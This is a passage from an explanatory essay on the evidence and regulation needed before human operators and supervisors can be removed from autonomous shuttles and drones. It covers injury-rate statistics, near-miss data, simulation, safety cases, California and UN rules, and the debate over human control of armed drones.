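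If one injury occurred, the distance needed to show a rate below one injury per million kilometres would rise to 4.7 million km, which would take the shuttles 91 years.

The calculation also assumes that the shuttle and its surroundings stay the same. Strictly, the distance count would restart at zero after each software update, and no manufacturer will leave its software unchanged for 58 years. A single small service therefore cannot prove from its own injury record that it meets such a target, and needs evidence from elsewhere.

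### Faster evidence and its assumptions

Pooling records is the simplest way to borrow evidence. If 50 airports each ran the same shuttle for 1,000 km a week, together they would cover 3 million km in 60 weeks. This works only if the services are alike. A record from dry, flat airfields is little help to an airport with snow and steep ramps, and a shuttle that a supervisor watches is not comparable with one that nobody watches. Pooling also requires companies to report every injury, because the pooled rate will look too low if a few don't.

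Near misses happen more often than injuries, so they provide evidence sooner. Suppose one near miss in 1,000 leads to an injury, and the shuttles have five near misses in 15,000 km. The 95% upper bound on the near-miss rate is then one per 1,400 km, which corresponds to one injury per 1.4 million km. The shuttles would meet the target after 15 weeks instead of 58 years.

The result depends on the assumed ratio of injuries to near misses. If one near miss in 100 leads to an injury, the same record is consistent with an injury every 140,000 km. The ratio may also change when the safety operator is removed, because near misses may rarely cause injuries precisely because operators sound the horn or steady passengers. A ratio measured with operators on board could therefore make a shuttle without them look much safer than it is.

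Simulation can cover millions of kilometres overnight and repeat scenes too dangerous to stage on a road. But a simulator contains only the hazards its designers thought of or recorded, and its pedestrians behave as the designers expect. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft UN rules would have authorities assess whether simulation results are credible and, if necessary, demand demonstrations, audits or extra tests. Simulating drives that have already taken place and comparing the results with the real ones is a useful check. If the simulated shuttle brakes smoothly where the real one jolted its passengers, the simulator can't be relied on to predict passenger falls.

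Combining the methods helps most when their weaknesses differ. Near misses on the road can be a source of new scenes for the simulator, and the simulator can show which near misses would have become serious without a person. But if both methods rely on the same mistaken model of pedestrians, their agreement is weak evidence that the person can be removed.

### The supervisor in the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If one step of the argument is "when the shuttle cannot identify an obstacle, it requests help from a supervisor", the supervisor is part of the system. The safety case must then cover the supervisor's error rate and the reliability of the connection, just as it must cover the brakes.

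Suppose a shuttle sends its supervisor a safety-critical question once every 1,000 km, or 1,000 times per million km. The supervisor gives a dangerously wrong answer to one question in 500, and the software rejects half of those answers. The shuttle then acts on one dangerous answer per million km. Suppose the connection also fails during one request in 200, and one failure in ten leaves the shuttle somewhere dangerous. That adds 0.5 dangerous events, for a total of 1.5 per million km, not counting the automation's own mistakes. A company that left the supervisor out of its safety case would miss all of these events, though not all of them would injure someone.

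The formula 3/*n* also gives the number of test questions needed to check an error rate. To show that supervisors make a dangerous mistake less than once in 500 questions, the company would need them to answer 1,500 test questions without making one. Ten supervisors could do this in ten working days by answering 15 recorded requests each per day. The questions should include poor pictures and confusing prompts, since easy questions would not show whether staff can handle hard ones. The result would describe the group as a whole, so it could miss one weak supervisor.

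*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) argues that a safety concept has to assume the connection can fail unless there is evidence that it can't, and finds that published safety analyses rarely deal with the consequences of such a failure. Brettin and colleagues want the vehicle to be able to reach a safe state by itself. They also object to calling every automatic halt a minimal risk manoeuvre, because a vehicle that brakes without assessing its surroundings can stop safely only by luck.

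Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems*, show how to find the failures that a safety case has to cover. They modelled a fleet with automated cars, an operations centre and a maintenance centre. For each phase of a trip, they traced the sequences of events that could follow a problem, and used fault trees to work backwards from a bad outcome to its possible causes. One tree starts with the operations centre failing to notice that a car has begun its emergency response. They identified 20 hazard scenarios arising from system failures, human mistakes and unsafe interactions.

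Because the assessment is qualitative, a company can use it as a checklist but has to supply its own failure rates. The assessment also shows why the company cannot simply multiply those rates as if the failures were independent. A storm could weaken the connection, produce more requests and tire the staff at the same time, and the safety case has to cover those conditions as well as average ones.

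### California's mileage and the UN's safety case

California uses both mileage and a safety case. A manufacturer of light vehicles must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then for another 50,000 with no driver in the seat, before it can run a regular driverless service. For vehicles with a top speed of 20 to 25 mph, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* and the testing rules require only 10,000 miles in each phase. Tallinn's shuttles could cover that distance in 16 weeks.

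These distances are too short to prove that injuries are rare. An injury-free phase of 50,000 miles is still compatible with one injury per 17,000 miles, and a phase of 10,000 miles with one per 3,300. The lower requirement for slow vehicles is defensible because slow crashes tend to do less harm, although this is less true for a frail passenger who is standing. The mileage requirement is more useful for detecting a poor system early. It also forces a manufacturer to gather some evidence with nobody in the driver's seat, when a test driver can't improve the safety record by intervening.

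Changes such as a new road type, a new area or a rise of more than 15 mph in the maximum speed require more testing, usually 25,000 miles for light vehicles. The California DMV's list of these changes for driverless testing does not include a new software version, so a manufacturer may have driven some of its test miles with software it no longer uses.

The manufacturer has to fill these gaps in its safety case. For driverless vehicles, it must explain what triggers remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, the average and maximum delays, how it tested the system with those delays, and how it trains its staff. The list omits how often assistants answer wrongly, the most useful number for judging whether the manufacturer can rely on them. The regulator can request more information, including that figure, and consult outside experts. According to the law firm Covington, the regulator must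 also find that a driverless service poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

The UN's new Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It has no equivalent of California's mileage phases. GlobalAutoRegs' record of a March 2026 session shows that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with a pass mark. Gardner (2026), writing for the law firm Shoosmiths, stresses that no single validation method is enough.

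Proposed guidance on the regulation indicates what an assessor would look for. To show that its tests are broad enough, a manufacturer could consider the environment, the skills the vehicle needs, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. The people who try the system should resemble its future users, so a manufacturer could not rely on its own engineers. If the automation helped cause a collision during testing, the manufacturer would have to show how it had dealt with the causes before approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

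This approach suits a small shuttle maker, which could never collect 3 million kilometres for each software version. However, the outcome depends on the assessor's skill, and two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same evidence. A manufacturer could also build its argument on remote help that the regulation hardly describes. The text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under one proposal, the next version would also define monitoring, assistance and intervention.

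### An airport shuttle

Taking the operator off a slow airfield shuttle is the easiest change to justify. The operator mainly handles falls, stuck doors and odd software behaviour. Without an operator on board, an injured passenger has to wait for field staff, so the airport has to measure how long they take to reach the farthest point of the route. Seat belts and runs without passengers can deal with much of the remaining risk. The company should also replay the last few months of takeovers to see what would have happened if the operator had not stepped in. If the shuttle hits someone in any replay, the operator should stay until the manufacturer has fixed the cause.

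Ending continuous watching needs stronger evidence, because the shuttle must then detect its own problems. Even if supervisors saw no problem that the shuttle missed during a 15,000 km trial, the true rate could still be as high as one missed problem every 5,000 km, or about one every five weeks at the weekly distance driven in Tallinn. That might be acceptable if a missed problem means a blocked service road, but not if it means driving towards an aircraft being refuelled. Where the law allows, the airport could end continuous watching on service roads away from aircraft and keep it near them.

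Live help on request should stay for now. Without it, the shuttle could perhaps sit safely in a lay-by for an hour, but its passengers would have to walk across an airfield or wait for somebody who did not know they were stuck. Answering a few calls a day costs little in staff if several services share a control room. Somebody also has to decide not to run the shuttles in freezing fog, and that person remains responsible whether or not anyone watches the shuttles.

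### A delivery drone

A drone has no one on board, so the first decision is whether a remote supervisor still needs to watch it. A supervisor watching dozens of aircraft on a map catches little that an alarm would not. How the drone behaves when it needs help and no one responds matters more. The company can test this by deliberately cutting the connection at every stage of a flight, over ground where a falling drone would hurt no one. The same trials should include blocked drop sites, low batteries and a recall of the whole fleet.

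A large drone fleet can gather experience much faster than a shuttle service. The 100 drones in the earlier example, each starting a trip every half hour, would make 2,000 flights in a ten-hour day. At 16 km per return trip, they would cover 3 million km in 94 days. However, their safety should be measured per flight rather than per kilometre, because much of the danger to people on the ground comes at take-off, landing and delivery. To show fewer than one injury per million flights, the fleet would need 3 million injury-free flights, which would take about four years.

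The supervisor can also do harm, for example by ordering a drone to land in a school playground when it could have flown home. If the trials show that the programmed response is usually better than the supervisor's choice, the company should remove that choice. Live help at the drop site can end if the drone reliably leaves when it is unsure, because the customer only misses a delivery.

Someone still has to close a route when a crane or a street party appears. A drone that cannot detect either will fly near the crane or over the crowd even if it follows its route exactly. The company could automate that job only if it had a reliable source of information about cranes and crowds, and building one may be harder than making the drone fly by itself.

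### An armed drone

The same questions are useful for an armed drone, but the last one has no purely technical answer. A person watching the target may notice an ambulance arriving or someone surrendering. If jamming prevents anyone from responding to the drone, it either breaks off the attack or strikes based on an earlier decision. The person can also cause harm by approving the wrong target, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

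An armed drone's reliability is hard to establish. The formula 3/*n* assumes a constant error rate, but an enemy changes its camouflage, decoys and jamming in response to the weapon. Armies may also never learn who died in a strike, so a record without known mistakes is weaker evidence than a shuttle's record without injuries. On a test range, engineers know what every target is and can measure how well the software recognises objects, but they cannot easily test whether it would correctly infer why people are running towards a lorry.

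Suppose trials overcame these problems and showed that a weapon attacked the wrong people half as often as trained soldiers did. Supporters would argue that an army that cares about civilians ought to use it. Opponents could accept every figure and still object that a person must make the decision to kill and answer for it. Better test results would not resolve that objection, so some campaigners would demand meaningful human control even over a very accurate weapon.

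The separate legal objection is that approving a type of target and an area before launch may not satisfy an attacker's duties to distinguish civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. Courts and governments have to settle that by interpreting the law or agreeing on new rules. Test results can show them what the weapon will probably do, but not how much judgment the law requires.

The moral objection has little force against software that only flies the drone to its search area, or against an interceptor that destroys an incoming missile. It would also be harder to defend if a weapon were shown to be more accurate than a person in conditions like those of the war, because its supporters would have to explain to a civilian's family why a less accurate human decision was preferable. No such demonstration is available. Until there is one, the practical and moral arguments both favour keeping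 a person in the decision to attack people.

### Removing people sooner or later

The most common argument for removing people early is that it saves money. Moving operators to a control room saves little until one person can cover several shuttles, so cost is mainly a reason to end continuous watching. Cheaper shuttles could also run more often and reach more people. But saving money doesn't prove that a shuttle detects its own mistakes, and the company that benefits from the saving usually assesses the evidence itself.

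Staff shortages are a stronger reason in some places. If a town cannot find anyone to drive a night bus, the alternative to a driverless shuttle may be no bus, and people will walk along an unlit road or drive home tired. A shuttle that is slightly less safe than a bus with a good driver could still be safer than walking or driving in those conditions. But a town that cannot find drivers may also struggle to find supervisors with the qualifications that German law, for example, requires.

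Supporters of removal also point to human error. The remote driver's crash in Tallinn and the wrong answer in Austin are examples, but accident records include people's mistakes and not the crashes they prevented. In the Phoenix replays, operators seem to have prevented 27 contacts in a year. Anyone who argues from human error should count both the mistakes and the prevented crashes, as well as the designers' errors, since a software mistake can affect every vehicle at once.

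The best argument for keeping a supervisor is that nobody can rule out rare disasters with a few years of data, and a person might be able to handle something the tests left out. But the supervisor may be equally unprepared for such an event. People who rarely intervene lose practice, and those in the Coventry simulator took 13 seconds to respond. A supervisor is therefore most useful when there is time to think, as when a passenger falls ill or a flood closes the route, and of very little use when a child runs into the road.

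Somebody should remain accountable, but that person does not need to watch a screen. The owner of a German shuttle, for example, is liable without monitoring it. Having a supervisor mainly to take the blame is worse than having none, because the company may feel less pressure to fix the vehicle. It is better to give responsibility to a named manager who can see the intervention records, has the money to correct faults and can stop the service without asking permission.

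Jobs are also part of this debate. The California Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, have vowed legal action against the state's new rules, according to Covington. Governments can reasonably protect workers or pay for retraining, but they should do so openly, because a safety rule that exists mainly to preserve a job may keep a person at work with nothing useful to do.
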